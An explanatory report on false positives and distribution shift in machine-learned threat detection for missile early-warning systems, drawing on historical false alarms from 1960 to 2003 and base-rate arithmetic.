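# Distribution shift and false positives in machine-learned threat detection for early-warning systems

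## How a warning system turns sensor readings into an alarm

An early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that a state uses to watch for incoming missiles and other attacks. Most of what its sensors pick up is harmless, such as space launches, test firings, forest fires and sunlight glinting off water. Anything a sensor picks up that might be a threat is called a candidate event until someone has judged it. Crews and software have to sort these candidate events and pass on the few that matter. Engineers are now adding machine-learned classifiers, programs that derive their own rule from past examples, to help with the sorting. A classifier can label a harmless event an attack when those examples differ from what the sensors pick up in service, or when they contain some quirk of the instrument that recorded them.

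Armed forces keep most data on warning systems secret, so any public account relies on a few documents. The most useful one on US warning systems is SI 534-16, an instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018, and its director, Hayes (2026), goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He warns that a newer instruction may have replaced it but thinks the basic design still holds. A 2022 Space Force directive matches the instruction on the main steps.

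### From a patch of heat to a phone call

A missile's engine gives off a bright infrared flare while it burns, and satellites usually detect this first. The main American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). At the time of C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), SBIRS had four satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and always view the same region. Two sensors on other satellites covered the poles. Each geosynchronous satellite has one sensor that scans the Earth continuously and another that crews can point at a region of interest. The hardware doesn't identify missiles. "All it really does is collect IR photons," the squadron commander, whose team interprets the data, told C4ISRNET.

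The exact method military software uses to pick a launch out of those photons is secret, but civilian fire-spotting satellites face a similar task. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes the usual approach. Software marks any spot that is unusually hot compared with its surroundings, using mid-infrared light at wavelengths of 3 to 4 micrometres. Hand-written rules then discard known nuisances such as sun glint and hot surfaces. Missile-warning software can also use a missile's movement as a clue, by linking detections from one moment to the next into a track, or estimated path. A false track is one that the software follows as a possible missile when there is none.

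The track then reaches a crew. A senior enlisted leader of the unit that runs these sensors describes the routine in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. A sound alerts the crew that something looks like a missile. An operator checks the object's trajectory and developing profile, and a second experienced operator verifies the assessment. The crew then notifies the Combined Space Operations Center, where staff work out which bases, ships and people are in the danger area. Much of this still happens by voice. During Iran's missile attack on US forces in Iraq in January 2020, the crew in Colorado telephoned the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain.

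Two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects must both confirm a suspected nuclear attack on North America, a rule called dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Seven ground-based radars can check a satellite report once the missile has climbed into their view. The Missile Warning Centers and the command centre of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, turn the results into a threat assessment for the US President and the Canadian Prime Minister, among others. All of this is part of a larger nuclear command network, which some estimates in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) put at more than 200 separate systems.

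### Detection, discrimination, notification

SI 534-16 divides the warning process into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as things that can resemble one. Discrimination means using characteristics such as heading and location to work out which detected events threaten US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres.

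According to the instruction, how well staff can accomplish each role is related to how many anomalous reports they produce. They can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For example, if solar glare sometimes looks just like a launch, a setting that catches every launch will also catch some glare.

Discrimination in this sense depends mostly on where a missile could come down. The instruction counts as a missile threat any missile event that could threaten North America, areas within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces or allies. Pre-planned American and Canadian launches go into a separate class, so a crew needs an accurate launch schedule as well as an accurate sensor. An infrared signature cannot show whether a foreign government has ordered an attack. Under the instruction, commanders assess whether an attack is under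 way, and NORAD's commander is responsible for that assessment for North America.

### Strategic and theatre warning

The instruction sets two different standards for how sure a crew must be. It allows "little room for error" in strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the homeland, and requires the information to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Theatre warning concerns shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a region. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, theatre commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result.

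This makes sense given the consequences of each mistake. A soldier who runs to a bunker on a false alarm loses a few minutes, while one who gets no warning may die. In the strategic case, a false warning could contribute to a nuclear war. The 2020 attack shows how little time there is for a theatre warning. A Space Force general said the missiles were in the air for six minutes, and the squadron's commander told C4ISRNET that his crew had reported within half the time the rules allowed. The crew's accounts are good evidence about speed but not about false reports, because the missiles that night were real.

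The theatre procedures also name the two basic errors. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and the unit responsible must cancel it immediately. A "mission failure" is a genuine event that an operator did not release. A false report becomes a false alarm, in the sense that matters most, only when someone passes it to decision-makers as a warning of an attack that is not happening. To prevent accidental releases, operators in peacetime must take two separate actions to send a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, when a mistaken message would do the most harm, the site commander may remove this safeguard by requiring only one action.

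The networks for both kinds of warning use the same satellites and the same control station in Colorado. Hayes points out that a fault in the shared equipment or data could therefore affect both at once. He is also sceptical of the demand for "unambiguous" information, since real-world information is normally degraded. That seems right, and the instruction's remark about anomalous reports tends to support him.

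### What a learned classifier does

A hand-written rule comes from an expert, who decides that a hot spot at a certain angle to the sun is probably glint. A learned classifier starts from recordings that people have already labelled. A training program adjusts its internal numbers until the classifier gives high scores to the recordings labelled "threat" and low scores to the rest. In a typical case, *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019), a study of fibre-optic cables that pick up vibrations from digging, used 150,000 signal samples, 40,000 from excavators and 110,000 from other sources.

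The trained classifier computes a score *s(x)*, say between 0 and 1, for each new recording *x*. Its users choose a threshold *t*, and the classifier labels the event a threat if *s(x)* is greater than *t*. A recording that scores 0.9 resembles the training threats more closely than a recording that scores 0.6 does, but the score does not by itself mean a 90% chance of a threat. Turning scores into probabilities requires a separate check against known outcomes.

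A harmless event with a score above the threshold is a false positive, and a real threat with a score below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the classifier labels as threats. Precision is the share of its threat labels that are correct. Suppose a classifier meets 10 real launches and 1,000 harmless events (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Launches missed | False positives | False positive rate | Precision |
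|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| 0.7 | 1 of 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 40 | 4% | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The classifier is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold *t* catches more real launches, but it also flags some harmless events whose scores fall in the same range. Lowering *t* can never increase the number of missed threats or reduce the number of false positives. This is another form of the adjustable relationship in SI 534-16.

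Detectors in other fields involve the same trade-off. *Early Detection of Thermoacoustic Instabilities in a Cryogenic Rocket Thrust Chamber* (2020) describes a learned warning signal for dangerous pressure oscillations in a rocket engine. The signal worked satisfactorily for six of eight instabilities. A lower threshold would have improved detection but produced more false alarms.

Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier or more information about each event, which often takes time to collect. In the excavator study, the goal was to detect 99.9% of excavators within 10 metres of the cable with at most one mistaken alert a month, over about 40 kilometres of cable that act as some 10,000 separate sensors. Meeting that goal required following each signal for 90 seconds. That delay may be tolerable for an excavator, but it would use up a quarter of a six-minute missile flight.

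Where to put the threshold depends on how many real detections the users can accept losing. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a classifier that sorts "tracklets", short series of detections that may or may not be a moving asteroid. It cut the false tracklets that people had to review each night by about 90% and lost 0.4% of the real objects. That is an excellent trade-off for overworked astronomers, but a filter with the same loss rate would have discarded about four of the roughly 1,000 missiles that the SBIRS crews counted in 2020.

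Asteroid research also gives a sense of ordinary error rates. *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (2025) trained four classifiers to separate near-Earth objects from other newly reported objects. One missed about 8% of the near-Earth objects and wrongly accepted about 5% of the others. Missile classifiers may do much better or worse, but their operators do not publish comparable figures.

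### Distribution shift and sensor bias

These error rates come from a particular set of test recordings, and they carry over to service only if the data there resembles those recordings. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in service. For example, suppose a spam filter trained on a law firm's mail is moved to a bakery. The bakery's customers send short messages full of prices and exclamation marks, and the filter marks them as spam because it is still applying a rule that fitted the law firm's mail.

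The asteroid survey's developers found eight main types of image among their tracklets, and the classifier performed poorly on types it had not been trained on. Early results suggested that further training could deal with one troublesome kind, bright horizontal streaks, but someone first had to notice the streaks and collect examples.

Sensor bias is a systematic feature of the recordings that comes from the instrument, the viewing angle or the background rather than from the object observed. For example, if someone photographs ripe bananas with one phone and unripe ones with another, and the first phone gives every picture a slightly warm tint, a classifier can learn to sort the pictures by tint. It will do very well on those pictures, but it will label an unripe banana as ripe when the photograph comes from the first phone.

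Suppose that most of the launch recordings used to train a warning classifier came from one satellite, most of the harmless recordings came from another, and the first satellite's detector reads slightly high. The classifier could then treat a raised background level as a sign of a missile. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the threat. This example is hypothetical, as no public document describes the training data of a military warning classifier. It shows how bias in the training data and distribution shift are connected, because the bias can go unnoticed until a shift exposes it.

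Sensor fleets change over time. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which launched its first satellite in 1970, and is preparing to field a new generation. A new ground system has also begun to take in data from a wide-field test satellite, according to the supplier's account in Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. Any classifier trained on data from the old sensors would have to handle data from the new ones.

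### Where learning can enter the chain

It is hard to establish how much of the present chain uses machine learning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports "simpler forms of AI" in today's early-warning sensors. Both descriptions could include hand-written rules, which have no training data for live data to differ from. The direction of change is clearer, since the US National Security Commission on AI, quoted in Tamburrini's *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023), recommended AI assistance for "early warning, early launch detection, and multi-sensor fusion".

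A classifier can be used earliest in track filtering, where it removes false tracks before they take up a crew's attention, as Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force is meant to do. Later, a classifier can sort objects by type, such as by class of missile. Mistakes at this stage matter even when the launch is real. SI 534-16 lists "event mistyping" as a separate error because a missile's type triggers particular actions at higher levels.

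A learned model can also combine readings from several sensors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides from the World Institute for Nuclear Security, compares manual and learned ways of doing this for a suspected shipment of radioactive material. In the manual version, experts write a rule that gives a positive result only if video shows the object and a detector finds radiation. In the learned version, a model takes in features from both sensors and produces one verdict with an estimate of its uncertainty. According to the slides, sensor fusion can be more robust than any single sensor, which is plausible. The drawback of the learned version is that its single result may hide a disagreement between the sensors, whereas anyone can read the manual rule and see which sensor disagreed.

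The most ambitious use of AI would be to judge intent. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI may be effective at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. A classifier also needs labelled examples, and nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions.

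A recent request from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, covers most of these points. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) invited companies to respond by 24 September 2026 with software that combines satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should tell closely spaced objects apart, attribute events to specific actors, and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts cannot find. This last task comes close to inferring intent. The software should issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. The alerts should be usable by an analyst, under human supervision, or in automated workflows.

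Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, attributes the demand for AI to the number of missiles and drones in recent wars and the shortage of interceptors, which leave operators very little time to choose targets. These are mainly theatre problems, and the solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) does not mention the nuclear warning chain. DIU sets figures for delay and data volume but not for false positives, and it asks for "significant" improvement in accuracy over existing systems. Companies must document their training and test data for government evaluators. The ability to validate a model against representative operational cases is listed only as an advantage for a bid, as is the ability to use synthetic data (simulated recordings in place of scarce real ones). Later stages of the competition may well bring stricter requirements, since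 DIU promises the selected companies further details.

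## Past false alarms and what caused them

No armed force publishes how often its warning systems are wrong, but governments have sometimes had to explain individual false alarms. The US alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because the United States has declassified internal memos and technical histories. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 depend mostly on what officers and officials chose to say.

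None of these systems is known to have used a learned classifier. Engineers wrote their rules by hand, so the incidents cannot show how a trained model would fail. They are still evidence of which inputs have reached warning computers without the designers having planned for them, and of how often false alarms had other causes.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three radar sites that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Its four antennas sent out flat beams, called fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer estimated an object's path from its position, course and speed in the fans.

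According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, the moonrise on 5 October set off alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest level. The moon's radar echoes appeared first in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one.

The antennas had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away. The computer probably matched the moon's echo to the wrong pulse. A radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. Matching the echo to a recent pulse makes the moon appear close.

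In 1957, the Air Force required that BMEWS reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon. The omission is understandable, since only a few years earlier receiving any radar echo from the moon had been considered remarkable (Department of Defense, 1961). The moon became a problem because the new radars were so powerful.

Accounts disagree about how seriously NORAD took the alarm. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Two official histories describe a much calmer response. Ray reports that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The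 Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, agree and add that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, did the same. The official version seems more reliable because the missing impact points are a specific technical reason for dismissing the alarm, although official historians may prefer a calm story. Neither history records how long the staff took to dismiss it.

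Thule also lacked a tracking radar that might have helped. The plans for BMEWS included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but construction of Thule's first one began only that October.

Engineers fixed the moon problem by keeping the moon's echoes out of the computer. Later false alarms came first from electrical interference caused by vehicles and test equipment near the antennas, and then from satellites and their fragments. The satellites set off alarms in both radar fans at Thule and at the second site in Alaska until engineers installed a modification in July 1961. The satellite alarms are the closest early parallel to distribution shift, because almost nothing was in orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirement in November 1957.

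An object in orbit caused another false alarm on 3 October 1979. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for the US Congress, records that a radar at Mount Hebo, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. The check that had worked in 1960, the absence of a predicted impact point, would not have helped because this report included an impact.

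### Sunlight on high cloud, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command post south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The data came from Oko, a satellite system that was designed to detect the infrared flare of missile engines and had been in service for only about a year. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false within minutes. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles somewhat later, picked up nothing.

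The usual explanation concerns the viewing geometry:

1. The satellite followed a long, stretched orbit that took it nearly 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere.
2. From there it viewed the American missile fields from the side, close to the visible edge of the Earth. A rising missile would then appear against black space, without the clutter of ground and cloud behind it.
3. A view from the side also skims the tops of clouds. Sunlight that hits high cloud at a shallow angle can carry on in roughly the same direction, much as a low sun glares off a wet road.
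4. It was midnight at the command post but afternoon over the missile fields, so the clouds there were in sunlight. A few days after the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the reflected light reached the sensor.
5. The software treated the bright spots as engine flares.

The side-on view was a sensible way to remove the most common source of false detections, but it left the system open to a rarer one. This rarer source appeared only when the season, the hour, the satellite's position and the weather all coincided, so months without a false alarm would have been poor evidence that the problem did not exist.

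Some accounts blame the alignment alone, while others also blame a defect in the program that should have filtered out such reflections. Petrov gave somewhat different reasons for his decision in different interviews. Russia has not published a full technical investigation, so the alignment remains a plausible explanation that fits the date and time.

### Real rockets, 1980 and 1995

Sometimes the sensors are right that a rocket is flying and the mistake concerns what it is for. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. According to GAO, the direction and trajectory of one of them appeared to give an impact point in the United States. The range of places such a missile might reach is called a threat fan, and early in a flight it can be very wide. (GAO at one point blames the Mount Hebo radar for this alert,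 although its own list connects that radar with the rocket body in October. One of the two is probably a slip.)

In the better-known case, on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. To Russian radar crews, its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Russian planners worried that even a single warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack.

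The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts doubt that the danger was as great as his statement suggests. Further radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

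The rocket was unfamiliar, which resembles distribution shift, but the missing notice matters more because if the crews had received it, they would have known to expect a research rocket.

### Exercise data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre showed a simulated mass Soviet missile attack as if it were real. According to U.S. Space Force's *721st MSG*, staff at Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new warning software, in which an off-line backup system would run a simulated world war. Some of the simulated data entered the live system.

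Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data flowed for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to state that it was confident no attack was under way. According to a headline on a National Security Archive posting, NORAD instead concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the beginning they had thought the warning very probably false, which is hard to reconcile with that headline.

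*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that a simulation already running on NORAD's computers as a test somehow crossed over to the live display. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the collection calls a distortion. Investigators could not reproduce the crossover. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

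In his letter of 14 March, he also wrote that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition." The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980), a memo from a week earlier, describes two new cases of test data entering the system as real data. In one, on 5 March, a coastal radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD, where staff recognised the error immediately. These failures were the same kind of mistake as the one in November, though the test data may have entered by a different route.

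NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before the November incident but did not get one for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test facility at a cost of $16 million. GAO considered the November failure preventable and expected the facility to stop this type of false alert.

### The faulty chip, 1980

A failing component in a small communications computer, not a sensor, caused the false alarms of May and June 1980. NORAD regularly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. The failing component replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

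The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, gives the timing of three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action. The failure on 3 June was more serious:

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
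| Less than 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 32 minutes | Senior officers end their conference on the threat |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's screens never showed these missiles because they received their data by a separate route. Its officers could also see that no radar or satellite had reported a launch, and duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The numbers differed from one command post to another, which would be unlikely in a real attack. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

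Technicians then added a software check to catch the fault if it returned. When it did, on 6 June, the check failed to identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes. Investigators eventually concluded that a 46-cent chip was the probable cause, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the suspected circuit's failure in tests.

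The message design was at least as much to blame as the chip. GAO attributed the failure partly to insufficient checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD changed its line-test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings with the numbers missing, and added a display at its command post showing what it was sending to everyone else.

In a famous story about one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report an attack by 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when another call corrected the mistake. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is evidence for June, because the faulty component in that alarm turned zeros into 2s and would produce such a number. However, in the 1979 version the aide first reported 250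 missiles, which does not fit this explanation.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, so a mistake can kill someone within seconds. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These incidents are the closest ones here to a classifier failure, because the software had to sort tracks by threat type and put real aircraft in the wrong class.

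On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Narrower criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been more suitable. The board also found that the aircraft's electronic identification had probably failed, and it criticised the crew's training and rules for opening fire.

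On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between an earlier fatal error and this one, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him, but nobody was hurt. Nobody discovered either fatal error until the aircraft was lost.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between units and the largely automatic way crews operated the system in a 2005 report on its performance. The Board also noted that coalition aircraft had made some 41,000 flights in an area with 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At that scale, even a very improbable failure could be expected to happen.

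### Would more training data have helped?

In some of the incidents, the sensors recorded something real that the designers had not planned for, or had planned for badly. In the others, the error came from hardware, procedures or test data. The table gives a judgement on what would have happened if a learned classifier had been in place and its developers had collected more data.

| Incident | Source of the error | Could more training data have prevented it? |
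|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Unforeseen echo | Yes, after a short period of recording with the new radar |
| Rocket body, October 1979 | Object falling from orbit | Probably, with enough earlier examples |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | Test data in the live system | No |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Hardware and message design | No |
| Sunlit cloud, 1983 | Rare viewing conditions | Possibly, if the recordings included the same alignment |
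| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Unfamiliar rocket and a lost notice | Unlikely, but the notice could have |
| Patriot, 2003 | Broad criteria, identification and procedures | Partly |

The moon is the easiest case to cover with training data because it rises so often, but recordings from older, weaker radars would have been useless, however many there were. The sunlit clouds are harder because developers would have needed data from the right season and hour, with high cloud in the right place. They would also have had to know that the bright spots were reflections to label them correctly.

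In the Tornado case, more training examples of friendly aircraft might have taught a classifier to distinguish them from anti-radiation missiles. But the British board criticized the range of threats as too wide for Iraq, so adding more foreign missiles to the training data could have made the problem worse.

A learned classifier might have done especially badly with the 1979 exercise data, which was designed to look like a Soviet attack. No recordings of a real attack exist, so the classifier's training examples of one would have to come from similar simulations, and it would probably have given the exercise a very high threat score. In 1980, the chip altered messages after the sensor data had been processed, so the error would not have reached a classifier working on that data.

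It is tempting to count how many false alarms belong to each group. GAO lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 on which senior officers held a threat assessment conference. Two involved objects that were really there, namely the falling rocket body and the Soviet training launch, and three came from test data or the faulty component. (The Department of Defense's memo mentions only a lower-level conference for 6 June, so even this small count is open to dispute.)

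These are also only the cases serious enough to reach senior officers. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence", and GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. If crews dismissed within seconds most of the false tracks from sensors, the public record will contain too few of them compared with computer failures that lit up screens at several command posts. A bigger problem is that no public record gives the number of harmless objects these systems handled correctly over the same period, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from it.

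## Why rare attacks and changed data produce false positives: the theory

Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 "false alarms" for every real event. These rough figures come from a press release by Space Systems Command, which buys the service's satellites and ground systems. The "false alarms" must be false tracks, because the president does not receive thousands of attack warnings a month.

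If the ratio applies to those 6,500 candidate events, only about five a month are real. Sodders does not define "real", but the word can hardly cover every missile launch, because SBIRS crews counted roughly 1,000 missiles in 2020, or more than 80 a month. She may mean only launches of particular concern, or the ratio may describe an earlier stage of processing, with far more tracks than crews see. In either case, harmless events vastly outnumber real ones, and that imbalance alone makes it hard for a classifier's threat labels to be right.

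### The arithmetic of rare events

Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how probable something is given a piece of evidence, shows how hard. Let *π* be the share of candidate events that are real, *d* the share of real events that the classifier detects, and *f* its false positive rate. Then:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all events that are real threats and get a threat label. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but get the same label. With 1,200 harmless events for each real threat, *π* is 1/1,201. The table assumes that the classifier detects every real threat, so *d* is 1.

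| False positive rate | False positives per real event | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 12 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 89% |

If one event in 1,000 is a missile, a false positive rate of 1% makes more than nine in ten threat labels wrong. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that called every event harmless would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every missile.

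The first row matches a machine-learned filter for false tracks that Space Systems Command is developing. Sodders reports a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks in which the filter could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. At the ratio she gives, 240 false tracks would remain for each real event. The filter is meant to reduce the crews' workload, but a track that passed it would still be far more likely to be false than real.

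This argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The "base rate" is the share of real events, *π* in the formula, and the fallacy is to ignore it. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions does almost as well, with 58% of its alarms genuine. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even with perfect detection. When attacks are this rare, a small rise in the false positive rate lowers precision far more than missing some attacks does.

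*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory, found that most machine-learned intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Erbacher calculated that a typical detector, applied to one organisation's incoming traffic in 2011, would produce about 443,000 false positives an hour and need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift to check them. These are worst-case figures because they treat each packet of data as a separate event, and he accepts that the problem is smaller for whole sessions. Missile warning involves far fewer events, and real ones make up a larger share of them than in Axelsson's example.

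Erbacher also points out that researchers often test detectors on data with far too many attacks. In one test set, 40% of the records were attacks. A detector that caught every attack and had a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of over 98% on such data, but 8% at the ratio in the Space Force's figures. He also found that published papers define "false alarm rate" in several incompatible ways, including one that measures missed attacks, so readers need to know the denominator of any quoted rate.

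These figures all concern launches. A nuclear attack on the United States has never happened, so its base rate is unknown, though certainly tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that one occurred every hundred years. At 6,500 candidate events a month, the warning system would handle 7.8 million in that time. A classifier that mistook 0.01% of them for an attack would produce about 780 false positives for the one real case. Other information would make some of these easy to dismiss, but the classifier's label alone would be very weak evidence of an attack.

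### Three ways the data can change

So far the false positive rate has been a fixed number, but distribution shift can change it.

Statisticians describe a source of data by a joint distribution, *P(x, y)*, which gives the probability of meeting a recording *x* whose true label is *y*. There are two ways to split it into factors:

*P(x, y)* = *P(x)* *P(y | x)* = *P(y)* *P(x | y)*

*P(x)* describes how common each kind of recording is, and *P(y | x)* is the chance that a given recording is a threat. *P(y)* is the base rate, and *P(x | y)* describes what threats and harmless events look like. The doctoral thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes.

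In covariate shift, *P(x)* changes and *P(y | x)* stays the same. For example, suppose a satellite that used to watch open desert now watches an oil-producing region, where gas flares burn day and night. The satellite records many more flares, but a given recording of a flare is as likely to show a threat as before.

Prior shift, which Piratla also calls label shift, is a change in *P(y)* while *P(x | y)* stays the same. When a war ends, launches might fall to a tenth of their former rate while forest fires and sun glint continue as before. The classifier's false positive rate would not change, but its precision would fall. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would drop from the 45% in the table above to about 8%. Engineers can correct for this with Bayes' rule if they know the new base rate. Moving from the intrusion test set, with 40% attacks, to real service is a prior shift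 in the same direction, since attacks are much rarer in service.

Concept shift changes *P(y | x)*, so the same recording may need a different label. For example, a country might begin to launch satellites on retired ballistic missiles. The flame and early flight path would look the same as when the rocket carried a warhead, but the correct label would now be "harmless". A classifier could not learn this from any number of old recordings. It would need new labels, or a launch notice like the one that did not reach Russian radar operators in 1995.

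Covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct label for any given recording stays the same. A rule that was right for every recording would still be right, but a trained classifier may not have learned such a rule. Piratla explains that the stable relationship may hold only for some of the features in a recording. The rest may be shortcuts, such as the background level of one detector, and a classifier trained on limited data can easily end up relying on them too.

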